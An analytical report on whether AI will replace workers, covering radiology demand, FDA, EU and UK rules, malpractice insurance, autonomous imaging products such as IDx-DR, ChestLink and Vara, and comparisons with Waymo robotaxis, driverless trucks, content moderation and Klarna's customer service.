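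Scan volumes may not keep growing that fast, because patients rarely pay the full price of a scan and whoever does pay can refuse. Suppose a health service has a fixed budget for reading scans. If reading becomes cheaper and the service still spends the whole budget, it buys more readings and employs the same number of radiologists, as with an elasticity of 1. If it cuts the fee and limits the number of scans, it spends less and employs fewer radiologists. Medicare's extra payment for computer-aided mammography showed that a payer can strongly influence what radiologists do, and the British hiring freezes show that an unmet need for scans doesn't guarantee the money to read them.

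Reading is also only part of the cost of a scan. Hospitals still need a scanner and a technologist to operate it. If reading was a fifth of the total cost (an assumed figure), making it free would cut that cost by only 20 per cent. In places with too few technologists, such as the San Francisco Bay Area, even free reading might not lead to many more scans.

The harm from unneeded scans also limits demand. CT exposes patients to radiation, and any scan can reveal something harmless that leads to more tests, such as the extra biopsies that followed computer-aided detection. Doctors presumably scan the patients most likely to benefit first, so each additional scan should bring less benefit at about the same risk. Demand for scans should therefore stop growing before the price reaches zero, unlike demand for something that becomes less useful but does no harm.

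Better software could postpone that point by raising fewer false alarms, or by finding diseases in people who don't currently get scans. Nobody can tell from the growth between 2000 and 2008 how close radiology is to that point, just as a mill owner in 1850 could not have predicted from past growth when people would have enough cloth.

### When machines can do the extra work too

Computers have often increased employment in occupations whose work they made cheaper. Bessen notes that the number of paralegals grew as law firms adopted software to search documents for lawsuits. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, their employment rose 13.7 per cent from 2008 to 2018, about twice the average for all occupations. On this view, if demand is elastic and machines only partly replace people, faster technical progress creates jobs faster.

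But Bessen limited the argument to the next ten or twenty years, partly because markets could saturate and partly because AI might learn to replace people completely in many more occupations. Weavers, paralegals and the radiologists who gave up film all benefited from extra demand because the new technology could not meet it alone; radiologists, for example, still had to read the digital images.

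Suppose a hospital's scans double from 100,000 to 200,000 a year because AI has made reading them cheaper. If radiologists still read every scan, but in half the time per scan, their total work stays the same. If software reads 60 per cent of the scans alone and radiologists read the other 80,000 at the old speed, their total work falls by a fifth even though demand has doubled.

Financial advice may already work partly this way. The Bureau of Labor Statistics suggests that automated advice is reaching people who could not have afforded a human adviser. Human advisers neither lose nor gain work when these people sign up, so the market for advice can grow while the number of advisers stays flat.

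History is also inconclusive about whether displaced workers will find other jobs. In cities that replaced telephone operators with dialling, young women's overall employment did not fall, because more of them became typists, secretaries and restaurant workers. The existing operators did worse. Ten years later, they were less likely to be working than similar women elsewhere, and those who had jobs were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. The younger women's move into other work depended on the telephone switch being unable to do tasks such as typing letters, which a language model can do.

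## How law, licensing and insurance limit autonomous systems

More demand for scans means more work for radiologists only as long as a person has to read each scan. Most hospitals still need that person, and the software's accuracy is only part of the reason. Regulators also clear most products only as aids to a doctor, and many insurers won't cover a diagnosis that no doctor has signed.

### What the FDA asks for

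The FDA's categories depend on how much a product leaves to the doctor. Under the FDA's *Product Classification*, triage software may move an urgent scan up the queue but may give no other information from its analysis. Software that helps judge whether a spot is cancerous may give more information, but the federal rule, *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* (eCFR), leaves all decisions about diagnosis and treatment to the doctor.

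Mousa writes that makers of assistive tools only have to match products already on the market. The rule is stricter for assistive cancer software, whose makers must show that doctors read scans better with it than without it. Makers of autonomous products must prove that the software will reject any scan it can't read reliably, such as one that is blurry or comes from an unusual scanner.

In October 2025 the company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to let manufacturers that already had one cleared product release similar ones without a new review. The agency refused on 1 April 2026. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the FDA had looked at several years of successful applications for one type of detection software and found that reviewers had put every one on hold, partly because of problems with performance tests. Many of these applications came from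 companies that had won authorization before.

The FDA also rejected the argument that radiologists would easily notice a faulty product. On a screening mammogram, a doctor often can't tell a correct alarm from a false one without a biopsy. This is a good reason to review software before it goes on sale, but it is also a problem for any system that relies on doctors to catch the software's mistakes.

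In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai says that AI assists with only about 1 per cent of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States, and blames regulation rather than technology. But the exemption it requested from the FDA would not have removed the radiologist. The American College of Radiology (2026) explained in its comments to the FDA that the exempted products would have gone only to sites whose users could interpret the images unaided. The FDA's refusal therefore slowed assistive software, though the agency still cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025 by the route that Harrison.ai wanted to shorten.

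The FDA now encourages companies to submit a plan for future changes to a model, and it can approve that plan in advance. This reduces a regulatory obstacle that Mousa described in 2025, the need for a new approval when a model is retrained.

### Who signs and who gets paid

Even after the FDA clears an AI system, a hospital might need a change in state rules before it could issue a report that no doctor has read, because American states license doctors. In England, the NHS's *Complying with Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)* tells developers that only trained, qualified humans can be responsible for evaluating an X-ray, and that AI may support their decisions but not replace them. In the European Union, *Council Directive 2013/59/Euratom* (2013) requires every medical exposure to radiation to take place under a practitioner's clinical responsibility.

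These rules make no exception for accuracy, so even software that never made a mistake would need a qualified person to take responsibility for its X-ray readings. They apply only to ionising radiation, a slightly arbitrary limit that includes X-rays, CT and mammograms but excludes MRI, ultrasound and photographs of the eye.

American insurers generally pay one fee for taking the images and another for a physician's interpretation, so a hospital that dropped the physician could lose the second fee. The developer of a new autonomous product can apply for a permanent billing code for it, but the American College of Radiology notes that the criteria include widespread use and solid published evidence. Hospitals may hesitate to use a product that insurers don't pay for, and without hospitals the product can't reach the widespread use it needs to qualify.

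The college also complains that radiology providers receive no dedicated payment for testing AI products or monitoring them after installation. A hospital that stopped having radiologists read some scans would need to do more testing and monitoring. Large hospitals could absorb the cost, but many small practices would have to trust the manufacturer.

Payment rules can't be the only obstacle to letting software read scans alone, because some health systems, such as Britain's National Health Service, work within a fixed budget and would keep whatever they saved. If fees were the main obstacle, these systems should be the first to allow it.

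### Why insurers exclude unsigned diagnoses

Under current American malpractice law, physicians are accountable for their mistakes whether or not they used AI, according to AJMC (2026). Insuring a radiologist who uses AI is therefore a familiar risk. When no physician has read the scan, the insurer has to judge the software instead. Mousa reports that standard malpractice contracts now often cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, with wording such as "no indemnity is afforded for diagnoses generated autonomously by software". The insurer Berkley has a clause called the "Absolute AI Exclusion".

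Diagnostic errors account for about a third of American malpractice payouts. A radiologist who misreads a scan usually harms one patient. Insurers worry that software would make very large payouts more likely, because a faulty update could cause the same error in every hospital that installs it and harm many patients before anyone notices.

Because one fault can cause many claims in the same year, software is more expensive to insure than radiologists even if it is exactly as safe on average. Suppose radiologists read a million scans a year and cause about 100 malpractice claims, each costing $300,000. If their errors are independent, there will be between about 70 and 130 claims in nearly every year. Now suppose software reading the same scans causes 50 claims in a normal year, but in one year out of 20 a faulty update causes 1,000 more. The average is still 100 claims a year, but the radiologists'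 insurer must be ready to pay about $39 million in a bad year, and the software's insurer $315 million.

Covering more hospitals doesn't spread the risk if they all use the same software. The insurer also has little idea how often a bad year will come. If it came one year in five rather than one in 20, the average would be 250 claims a year. Yet three years could easily pass without one at either rate. That uncertainty may be why some insurers refuse cover instead of charging more.

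The damage depends on how quickly someone notices the fault. If the hospitals in the example stopped using the software after one month, the faulty update would cause about 83 extra claims rather than 1,000. The software's worst year would then cost about as much as the radiologists' worst year. Good monitoring could therefore do more than a small improvement in accuracy to make autonomous software insurable.

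### IDx-DR and the maker's promise to pay

IDx-DR, the eye-screening software that the FDA authorized in April 2018, either detects more than mild diabetic retinopathy and refers the patient to a specialist, or does not detect it and recommends another test in 12 months (ACP, *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems*, 2018).

The FDA's decision, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, restricts the software to one camera model, in addition to the limits on patients and image quality, and bars doctors from using it to look for other diseases, such as glaucoma. It includes a warning that a patient who gets no result from the software may have a cataract or serious retinopathy.

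The company tested IDx-DR on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The staff who took the photographs had never photographed eyes before and received four hours of training. Among the 819 patients with usable results, the software caught 173 of the 198 who had the disease, a sensitivity of 87.4 per cent, and its specificity was 89.5 per cent. The targets set before the trial were 85 per cent for sensitivity and 82.5 per cent for specificity.

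The FDA allowed software to screen for retinopathy on its own even though it missed one in eight patients who had the disease. A missed case can usually wait until the next yearly test, and the software is meant for ordinary clinics, where many patients might otherwise get no eye examination. The same miss rate would be hard to defend in software that detects bleeding in the brain.

Digital Diagnostics, which makes IDx-DR, dealt with the insurance problem by taking on the risk itself. According to Mousa, it carries product liability insurance and promises to reimburse clinics for damages caused by the algorithm's mistakes, but only if they used the software exactly as the FDA's label requires. In the company's *Committed to Ethical AI Healthcare*, founder Michael Abramoff presents this acceptance of legal liability as unique to Digital Diagnostics.

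A maker's indemnity shifts the risk of many simultaneous claims to the maker, since a fault that appeared in every clinic at once would lead them all to claim from the same company. *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) models a related promise, in which professionals who use AI pledge to pay for their failures. With the values Bauer chose for British radiology, the provider's ability to pay limits the pledge before contract law does. The values are rough, but a small AI company with thousands of customers would face the same problem.

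The FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* now lists AEYE Health and Eyenuk alongside Digital Diagnostics in the category the agency created for IDx-DR.

### ChestLink and the limits of a CE mark

In March 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit received a CE mark, the certification needed to sell a medical device in the EU, for its ChestLink software, which reports some chest X-rays without a radiologist. ChestLink issues a final report only for X-rays it classifies with high confidence as showing nothing that needs action. It sends all others to a radiologist.

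Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* gives two reasons for this narrow scope. Radiologists often disagree about abnormal X-rays, and they also know the patient's medical history, whereas the software analyzes only the image. The company recommends first running the software on a hospital's old X-rays to find out how many it could handle there. Staff then supervise its preliminary reports before it issues any by itself.

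Finnish researchers tried ChestLink on 10,000 X-rays from primary care, and Oxipit (2022) announced a sensitivity of 99.8 per cent, a specificity of 36.4 per cent and no missed critical findings. The software therefore cleared just over a third of the normal X-rays and left the rest to radiologists. Oxipit says that up to 80 per cent of X-rays in primary care are normal. At that upper limit, ChestLink would remove about 29 per cent of a clinic's reporting, which is consistent with the company's estimate of up to 30 per cent. However, Fischer (2022), in *Oxipit scores CE Mark for first autonomous AI application, ChestLink*, reports that the company claimed 15 to 40 per cent.

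The CE mark let Oxipit sell ChestLink in 32 European countries, but it didn't make autonomous reporting lawful in all of them. *Autonomous Radiology AI*, an analysis from the time by the consultancy Hardian Health, explains that the mark certifies a product's safety and performance. Hospitals must also comply with radiation law, which Hardian reads as requiring a trained human to evaluate each X-ray, and with data protection law, which may require a patient's explicit consent to an automated decision.

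Oxipit acknowledged in *UKIO 2025 reflections* (2025) that British radiation rules still didn't permit autonomous reporting unless certain conditions were met, such as a radiologist signing off the automatic report. With that sign-off, reporting would be faster but no longer autonomous. In March 2026, the Swedish imaging company Sectra (2026) agreed to buy Oxipit, so at least one established supplier thinks the product has a future.

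### Vara's certificate for normal mammograms

On 2 September 2026 Vara, the Berlin company whose software the PRAIM trial used, announced a CE mark for what it calls autonomous triage. The software can report a clearly normal screening mammogram without a radiologist, and at least one radiologist reads each of the others. According to *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (2026), a release on the site of Vara's investor VI Partners, no other breast AI has such a certificate. Vara's certificate covers organised screening of the general population, not women with symptoms.

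Vara says that showing it would notice a change in performance at a particular site was a bigger obstacle than the algorithm's accuracy. Performance could change, for instance, after a clinic bought a new mammography machine or began screening younger women. Vara's monitoring system, ATMON, sets the score below which the software may clear a mammogram at each site. It also tracks equipment changes, daily performance signals, and the rates at which the site finds cancers and recalls women. If any of these moves outside set limits, radiologists go back to reading every mammogram at that site.

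This monitoring should work best against the fault that insurers fear most, one that affects every site at once. Vara's software handles about 250,000 screenings a month, so a drop of a fifth in the cancers found across all its sites would mean more than 300 missing cancers a month and would be obvious within weeks. A small fault at one site is harder to detect. Suppose that a site screens 1,500 women a month and normally finds 10 cancers. If the software began to miss a fifth of them, the site would find about eight, but chance alone would produce eight or fewer in about one month out of three. The fault could therefore go unnoticed for a long time unless another signal revealed it.

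Returning to full human reading also requires enough radiologists. In the PRAIM calculation, leaving tagged mammograms unread would have cut reading work by 56.7 per cent. A site that had reduced its radiologists' hours by that much would need 2.3 times as many hours on the day the monitoring system switched it back. Screening programmes would have to keep spare staff, borrow them from elsewhere or let the queue grow, so they might not achieve the full saving.

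The radiologists who return may also be out of practice. Bauer cites a study of experienced doctors who performed colonoscopies without AI. They found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of the procedures before they had got used to working with AI, and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. Other researchers dispute that AI caused the drop. In Bauer's model, the share of cases that people must work through to keep their skill rises as the AI improves, reaching 92 per cent for radiology. That figure is probably too high, because Bauer assumes that people learn only from the AI's failures, whereas radiologists also learn from cancers the AI detects.

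Vara says that screening programmes "will not adopt autonomous triage in clinical practice tomorrow" and are not meant to, because each country's guidelines have to allow it. The company sees the certificate mainly as something that guideline writers can now consider.

They have good reasons to take their time. According to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, PRAIM, the main published study behind the certificate, tested software that supported two human readers. Vara also hasn't named the body that certified the product, and its documents give different figures for its share of German screening.

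### What human oversight means in the EU

Vara presents ATMON as the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices like this one. The Next Web reports that the EU has postponed this Article 14 requirement until 2 August 2028 for medical devices. The act also requires suppliers to tell hospitals how a system performs and how people should oversee it. EMJ's *Ethical AI in Radiology* (2026) adds that the responsibility doesn't lie with suppliers alone.

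The act's effect on radiologists' work depends on what regulators count as oversight. If somebody has to look at every case, the act will rule out autonomous reading. Vara interprets oversight as something people can do for the system as a whole, by watching its results and taking over when something changes. Under that interpretation, a few specialists could oversee software that reads hundreds of thousands of mammograms. The older radiation directive would still apply, and national authorities would have to decide whether a practitioner can be responsible for a mammogram that no practitioner has seen.

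### Mitchell Katz and the radiologists

Mitchell Katz, the head of New York City's public hospitals, told a Crain's New York Business forum on 25 March 2026 that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if hospitals were prepared to take on the regulatory challenge. Under his plan, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace*, AI would read mammograms first and radiologists would check only the abnormal ones. Katz expected major savings and wider access to screening, and asked the other hospital chiefs why they weren't all pressing New York State to change its rules.

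Two of them supported the idea. Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital group with little money to spare, said it would be "a game-changer". David Lubarsky of the Westchester Medical Center Health Network said that the AI used there was better than humans, and that for women not at high risk a negative result was wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. (Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) attributes the remark about being better than humans to Katz.)

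In the Swedish MASAI trial, doctors diagnosed cancer between screening rounds in about 18 of every 10,000 women screened by two radiologists without AI. Lubarsky's rate of 3 in 10,000 is so much lower that it probably measures something else, perhaps cancers that a radiologist saw on the same mammogram and the AI missed. By that measure, the German software missed cancer in about 1.3 of every 10,000 examinations it tagged as normal. Lubarsky's figure is therefore believable, but it doesn't show that the AI is better than humans.

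Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that any attempt at AI-only reading "would immediately result in patient harm and death", and called the administrators "confidently uninformed". Some patients would almost certainly come to harm, but radiologists also miss cancers every day, so AI-only reading should be judged by whether it would miss more. No trial has tested Katz's plan in a country where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, so neither Katz nor Suhail can be as sure as they sound.

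Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, argued that replacing radiologists would save too little money to rescue the department. AuntMinnie's *ARRS* reports his talk of 12 April, in which he said that radiology labour makes up less than 1 per cent of the department's $9.2 billion budget. Replacing every radiologist would therefore save less than $92 million a year, while the department expects its deficit to reach $1.2 billion within four years. Few managers would call that saving negligible, but it may be too small to justify a long fight with lawyers, legislators and the department's own doctors. Brunner expected all of them to resist, and added that the technology wasn't ready anyway.

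### Real risk or protection for radiologists

Economists have long suspected that professional licensing keeps out competitors as well as protecting customers. Radiologists have an interest in rules that require a radiologist. In the joint statement *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, three British bodies (IPEM, the Royal College of Radiologists and the Society of Radiographers) say that AI "must enhance, not replace, clinical expertise", a principle that sets no level of accuracy at which AI could replace that expertise.

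But some who don't benefit from the rules also want caution. Malpractice insurers have no reason to protect radiologists' jobs, and could earn premiums from autonomous software if they knew how to price the risk. Their exclusions suggest that the risk is real, or at least that nobody can yet measure it well. Radiologists have not always resisted automation either, and those with months of unread X-rays have less to fear from software that reads the most routine ones. According to Hardian Health, Nicola Strickland, a former president of the Royal College of Radiologists, often named sorting normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones as a useful job for AI in the NHS, which had a large backlog.

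Differences between the rules help to distinguish controlling risk from protecting workers. The FDA's requirements for IDx-DR set a performance standard, and any company that meets it can sell a product. England's radiation rule depends on who does the reading, so better software can't satisfy it. Performance standards are easier to defend as a way of controlling risk. A rule about who does the work may have started for the same reason, when only people could read an X-ray, but it still protects those workers after that reason has weakened.

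Even so, a requirement for a human signature, unlike a performance standard, gives an injured patient an identifiable person to hold responsible, with insurance to pay the damages. A manufacturer can provide this instead, as with IDx-DR, so a law could require somebody to carry adequate insurance without specifying a doctor.

### Signatures in other occupations

Lawyers have similar protection. Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every document filed in a federal civil case. By signing, the lawyer certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. People without a lawyer sign for themselves, so they can already use AI in place of one, at their own risk. States also forbid unlicensed people to practise law. Therapists in Illinois have gained protection from AI too. AJMC reports that the state restricts the use of AI in therapy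 without a licensed professional. Oregon bars AI from using titles such as "nurse", but this does less to protect the work itself.

A rule that requires a signature protects the person who signs, but not necessarily the hours of work behind the document. Suppose a junior lawyer spends eight hours drafting a court filing and a senior lawyer spends two hours revising and signing it. If AI writes the draft and the senior lawyer spends three hours checking it, the firm still complies with Rule 11 and uses 70 per cent less labour. The rule doesn't protect the junior lawyer, because the court never needed the junior lawyer's signature.

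If carefully checking a report drafted by software turned out to be much quicker than reading a scan and dictating, hospitals could need fewer radiologist hours per scan without any change in the law. A radiologist would still sign each report. In June 2026 the FDA gave Aidoc's software for drafting chest X-ray reports its breakthrough designation, which speeds up review but doesn't permit sale, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). Harrison.ai's drafting software received the same status in November, according to the company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). But liability discourages quick checks, since a radiologist who signs a wrong draft after a glance is still responsible for it.

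Most programmers need no licence and don't have to take legal responsibility for their work by signing it off, so their employers can let AI agents release unreviewed code as soon as they judge it worth the risk. This makes programming a useful comparison with radiology, though the two also differ in non-legal ways, such as how easily a computer can test the result.

### How to tell whether law is the real limit

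The clearest evidence would come from a change in the rules while the software stayed the same. If New York let hospitals use AI alone for low-risk mammograms, and many did within a year or two using products they already owned, Katz would be right that regulation had been holding them back. If hardly any did, the obstacle would more likely be insurance, cost or doubts about the software.

Comparing countries that already have different rules is a weaker version of this test. Oxipit has been able to sell ChestLink across the EU since 2022, while England requires a human to take responsibility for each X-ray. If hospitals in a country that permits autonomous reporting use it for most of the X-rays it can clear, English law is probably preventing much automation. If they seldom use it, changing English law alone wouldn't achieve much. A fair comparison would have to account for differences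 in staff shortages and in what hospitals pay for a reading.

Veterinary radiology might help test whether law and liability are what limit automation. The FDA doesn't require companies to get approval before selling veterinary devices, and a missed tumour in a dog leads to much smaller damages than one in a person. If software reads most animal X-rays alone while similar software for people still needs a radiologist, law and liability would be the most likely reasons. If vets also insist on a human reader, the software probably isn't good enough.

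In the Finnish test, ChestLink sent almost two thirds of the normal X-rays, and nearly all the abnormal ones, to a radiologist because its confidence was too low to clear them. Changing the licensing rules would not raise that confidence. An English hospital would still need a human to take responsibility for the normal X-rays that ChestLink could clear.

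## Where machines already work without case-by-case checking

Taxi drivers don't sign off on each trip, and once a state lets a driverless taxi company operate, nobody has to approve its trips one by one either. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, now has about 4,000 driverless cars on American streets. This is hard to explain with any theory in which the risk of serious mistakes keeps people in their jobs, because a driving mistake can kill someone. Machines also remove social media posts, answer customers and translate text without a person checking every result, but mistakes in that work usually do far less harm.

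### Driverless taxis

The first forecasts for driverless cars, including Sergey Brin's in 2012, set dates that were much too early. In 2016 Ford planned to have driverless cars in ride-hailing services by 2021, and Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer expected them to provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

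Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023 (IIHS, 2026, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*). By September 2026 it was in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It plans to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*) and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). As of October, meeting the first target meant doubling the fleet in about ten weeks, so the new dates may deserve some of the scepticism that the old ones did.

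Engineers call these cars Level 4, meaning they do all the driving without supervision, but only under certain conditions. Waymo chooses the streets where its cars drive and can withdraw from those that cause trouble. In 2026 it stopped using freeways for more than two months. This is the kind of partial automation in which the machine takes the easier cases, though Waymo selects them mostly by location.

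### Crash rates against human drivers

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers. Up to June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, and about three of them had been in crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. At the average human rate for the same areas, the number would have been about 58. About 180 Waymo cars had been in crashes that caused any injury, 82 per cent fewer than the 1,020 or so expected at the human rate.

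The human figures come from police reports and official estimates of miles driven. Waymo leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and counts its own crashes whoever was at fault. It also raises the human injury rate, because an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to the police. This adjustment favours Waymo, but without it the difference would still be about 74 per cent.

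Crashes that set off an airbag were also 82 per cent rarer. This helps answer another objection, that many of the cars are empty and so have nobody inside to injure, because an airbag goes off whether or not anyone is in the car. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that 47.9 per cent of Waymo's miles in California had no passenger aboard in the third quarter of 2026.

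The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, reached a similar result by a different method. Its researchers took the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government, removed duplicates and incidents that weren't crashes, and judged which of the rest an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Only 22 per cent of 736 crashes qualified. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these reportable crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers. Their injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

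In the IIHS study, Waymo's advantage over human drivers was 76 per cent in Phoenix and 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, Waymo did 4 per cent worse than people. Waymo's own figures for injury crashes show its biggest advantage among those cities in San Francisco. The two studies cover different kinds of crashes over different periods, so I wouldn't trust either one's ranking of cities.

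Insurance claims are a third measure. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injuries than human drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reductions were 86 and 90 per cent when the comparison was limited to people driving recent cars with driver-assistance features, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

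None of these studies compares Waymo with sober, alert professional drivers, the drivers its cars compete with. The average human rate includes drunk and exhausted drivers. Waymo's cars had also driven too few miles for a useful comparison of deaths. Americans have roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, and at that rate only about three would be expected over the distance Waymo's cars had covered.

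Crash rates also miss some kinds of failure. Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing, at least 25 times in Austin during the 2025–26 school year. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 to fix the fault. In November 2026 the federal road-safety regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 of the cars, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo said the repair was complete (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Every car runs the same software, so they can all share a fault, which is the sort of problem medical insurers worry about.

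### The remote staff

In uncertain situations, a Waymo car can send a question to a person in an office. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that these assistants don't watch the cars continuously or steer them, and that the software can reject their answers. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars and more than 400,000 rides a week, or just under two minutes of remote work per ride.

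In California the self-driving cars stopped for remote help 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, about 4 times per 100 rides or once every 200 miles. Most rides therefore seem to finish without any help, though the figure may leave out questions that staff answered while a car kept moving. The cars drive without anyone checking each trip, and staff are available for unusual cases.

Remote staff can make a driverless car's driving worse. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus after a remote assistant gave it wrong information. The driverless-car companies had assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

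A bigger weakness is that many cars can need help at once. During a blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026). Seventy assistants are plenty on a normal day, but a blackout causes the kind of overload that Wang and Rachev modelled.

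As it stood in May 2026, SB 1246 would have required at least one remote worker for every five robotaxis. With 3,000 cars on the road, Waymo would have needed 600 people on duty, which works out to about 15 minutes of work per ride. A four-mile ride at 15 miles an hour takes 16 minutes, so the rule could have brought back nearly as much labour as the software had removed. The committee cites research in which people did best supervising five to seven vehicles, but they were monitoring them continuously, which Waymo's assistants don't do.

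### Who pays for a crash

The United States has no federal law on who pays when a driverless car hurts someone. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Self-Driving Vehicles*, injured people sue under state law, and they may bring their claims against the manufacturer, the software developer or the fleet operator instead of the driver. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law.

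According to Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*, Waymo has simplified this by accepting responsibility for its driving system everywhere it operates, including Austin and Atlanta, where Uber looks after the cars. An injured person therefore has one company to sue, with a very rich parent company.

Tesla tries to leave more of the liability with others, and it hasn't disclosed how it insures its robotaxis in Austin. In 2025 a court ordered it to pay $243 million over a fatal crash in Florida involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. The jury assigned Tesla a third of the blame, but $200 million of the award was punitive damages against Tesla alone.

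Changing Lanes argues that regulators should refuse permits to companies that won't accept full liability, because a company that trusts its software will be willing to pay for the software's mistakes. I mostly agree, though willingness to pay also depends on how much money a company has.

Other costs can exceed the payout. Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, settled with a badly injured pedestrian for $8 million to $12 million and paid a $112,500 fine. It also lost its California permits after it was not fully candid with the regulator about the crash. General Motors later closed the service, having lost more than $10 billion on it.

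A machine can be the better choice even when errors are very expensive, if it makes fewer of them. If each crash that killed or seriously injured someone cost $2 million (an invented figure), Waymo's three crashes would have cost about 2 cents per mile, compared with about 43 cents for the human drivers' 58.

### What has happened to drivers

A union of Uber and Lyft drivers in Atlanta says that Waymo is pushing down its members' pay (Landymore, 2026, *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*). Nobody seems to have measured this properly, but it is plausible because these drivers are paid by the trip. If robotaxis take some of the trips, the first effect should be longer waits and lower earnings, even if no one loses a job.

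The possible effect on drivers' jobs is still modest. In September 2026 Waymo gave about 51,000 rides a day in California. If a full-time driver completes 15 rides a day, Waymo would be replacing the work of 3,400 drivers, or fewer if some passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a bus. With five times as many cars, it would replace a much larger share of drivers' work.

### Driverless trucks

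Driverless trucks are well behind driverless taxis. In spring 2025 the company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, which made the truck. The observer wasn't there to drive, but Aurora was still paying someone to sit in the cab. Another developer, Kodiak, started with trucks that carry sand on private roads in the Texas oilfields, where there is less traffic.

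California is a poor place to look for effects on truckers because it didn't allow driverless trucks over 10,001 pounds, even for testing, until April 2026. A union leader estimated that removing drivers would eliminate a quarter of a million jobs in the state, according to Insurance Journal's *California Governor Vetoes Bill to Have Human Drivers Ride in Autonomous Trucks* (2023). That figure seems to count everyone who drives a vehicle over that weight, from delivery vans upwards, so it would measure how many jobs are exposed to automation.

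Nationally, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.8 million heavy-truck drivers in 2018 and nearly 2.1 million in 2024. Both counts predate Aurora's first driverless delivery, so they can't show its effect, and later counts may not show it for some time. If 1,000 driverless trucks each did the work of three drivers, they would replace about 0.15 per cent of the workforce, and an ordinary change in freight demand would hide that.

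A trucker's job is also harder to split than a taxi driver's. Truckers inspect the vehicle, secure the load and deal with people at pickup and delivery. A company can automate the highway stretch and have local drivers take over at depots, but it has to pay for two handovers on every trip.

### Content moderation

Social media companies have automated far more of their decisions than hospitals have. No company could pay people to look at everything its users post, and Mousa reports that machines make 94 per cent of moderation decisions on Facebook and 98 per cent on Instagram.

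The machines did not have to be very accurate before they could work without case-by-case checking. In January 2025 Meta, which owns both sites, estimated that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. People probably made some of those mistakes, but an error rate anywhere near that would be unacceptable in a driverless taxi.

Meta can tolerate wrong removals because each one costs the company little. Suppose that a check costs 50 cents and catches 80 per cent of errors, and that 15 per cent of removals are wrong. Checking every removal would then be worthwhile only if each mistake cost Meta more than about $4. A user who loses a post, or a business that loses its account, may value it at far more than that, but Meta doesn't pay for their loss. American law also gives platforms broad protection from lawsuits over what they remove and what they leave up.

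When platforms remove posts automatically, users do some of the checking for free by complaining. The European Union's Digital Services Act allows automatic removal but bars platforms from deciding the resulting complaints by automated means alone, so human reviewers concentrate on the disputed cases. This works badly for harmful posts that the software misses, since the person who posted them won't appeal.

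The percentages don't measure how many moderators have lost work. A machine that deletes a million obvious spam messages adds a million decisions to the total, many of which no person would have made.

### Customer service

Companies have changed their minds about automation most publicly in customer service. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in a month, two thirds of its customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that too much attention to cost had lowered the quality of service. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

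Klarna kept the assistant and started with a small recruitment pilot of far fewer than 700 people, so the episode doesn't prove that the automation failed, though people often cite it as proof. More likely, the software could handle the routine questions but Klarna had given it too many of the others.

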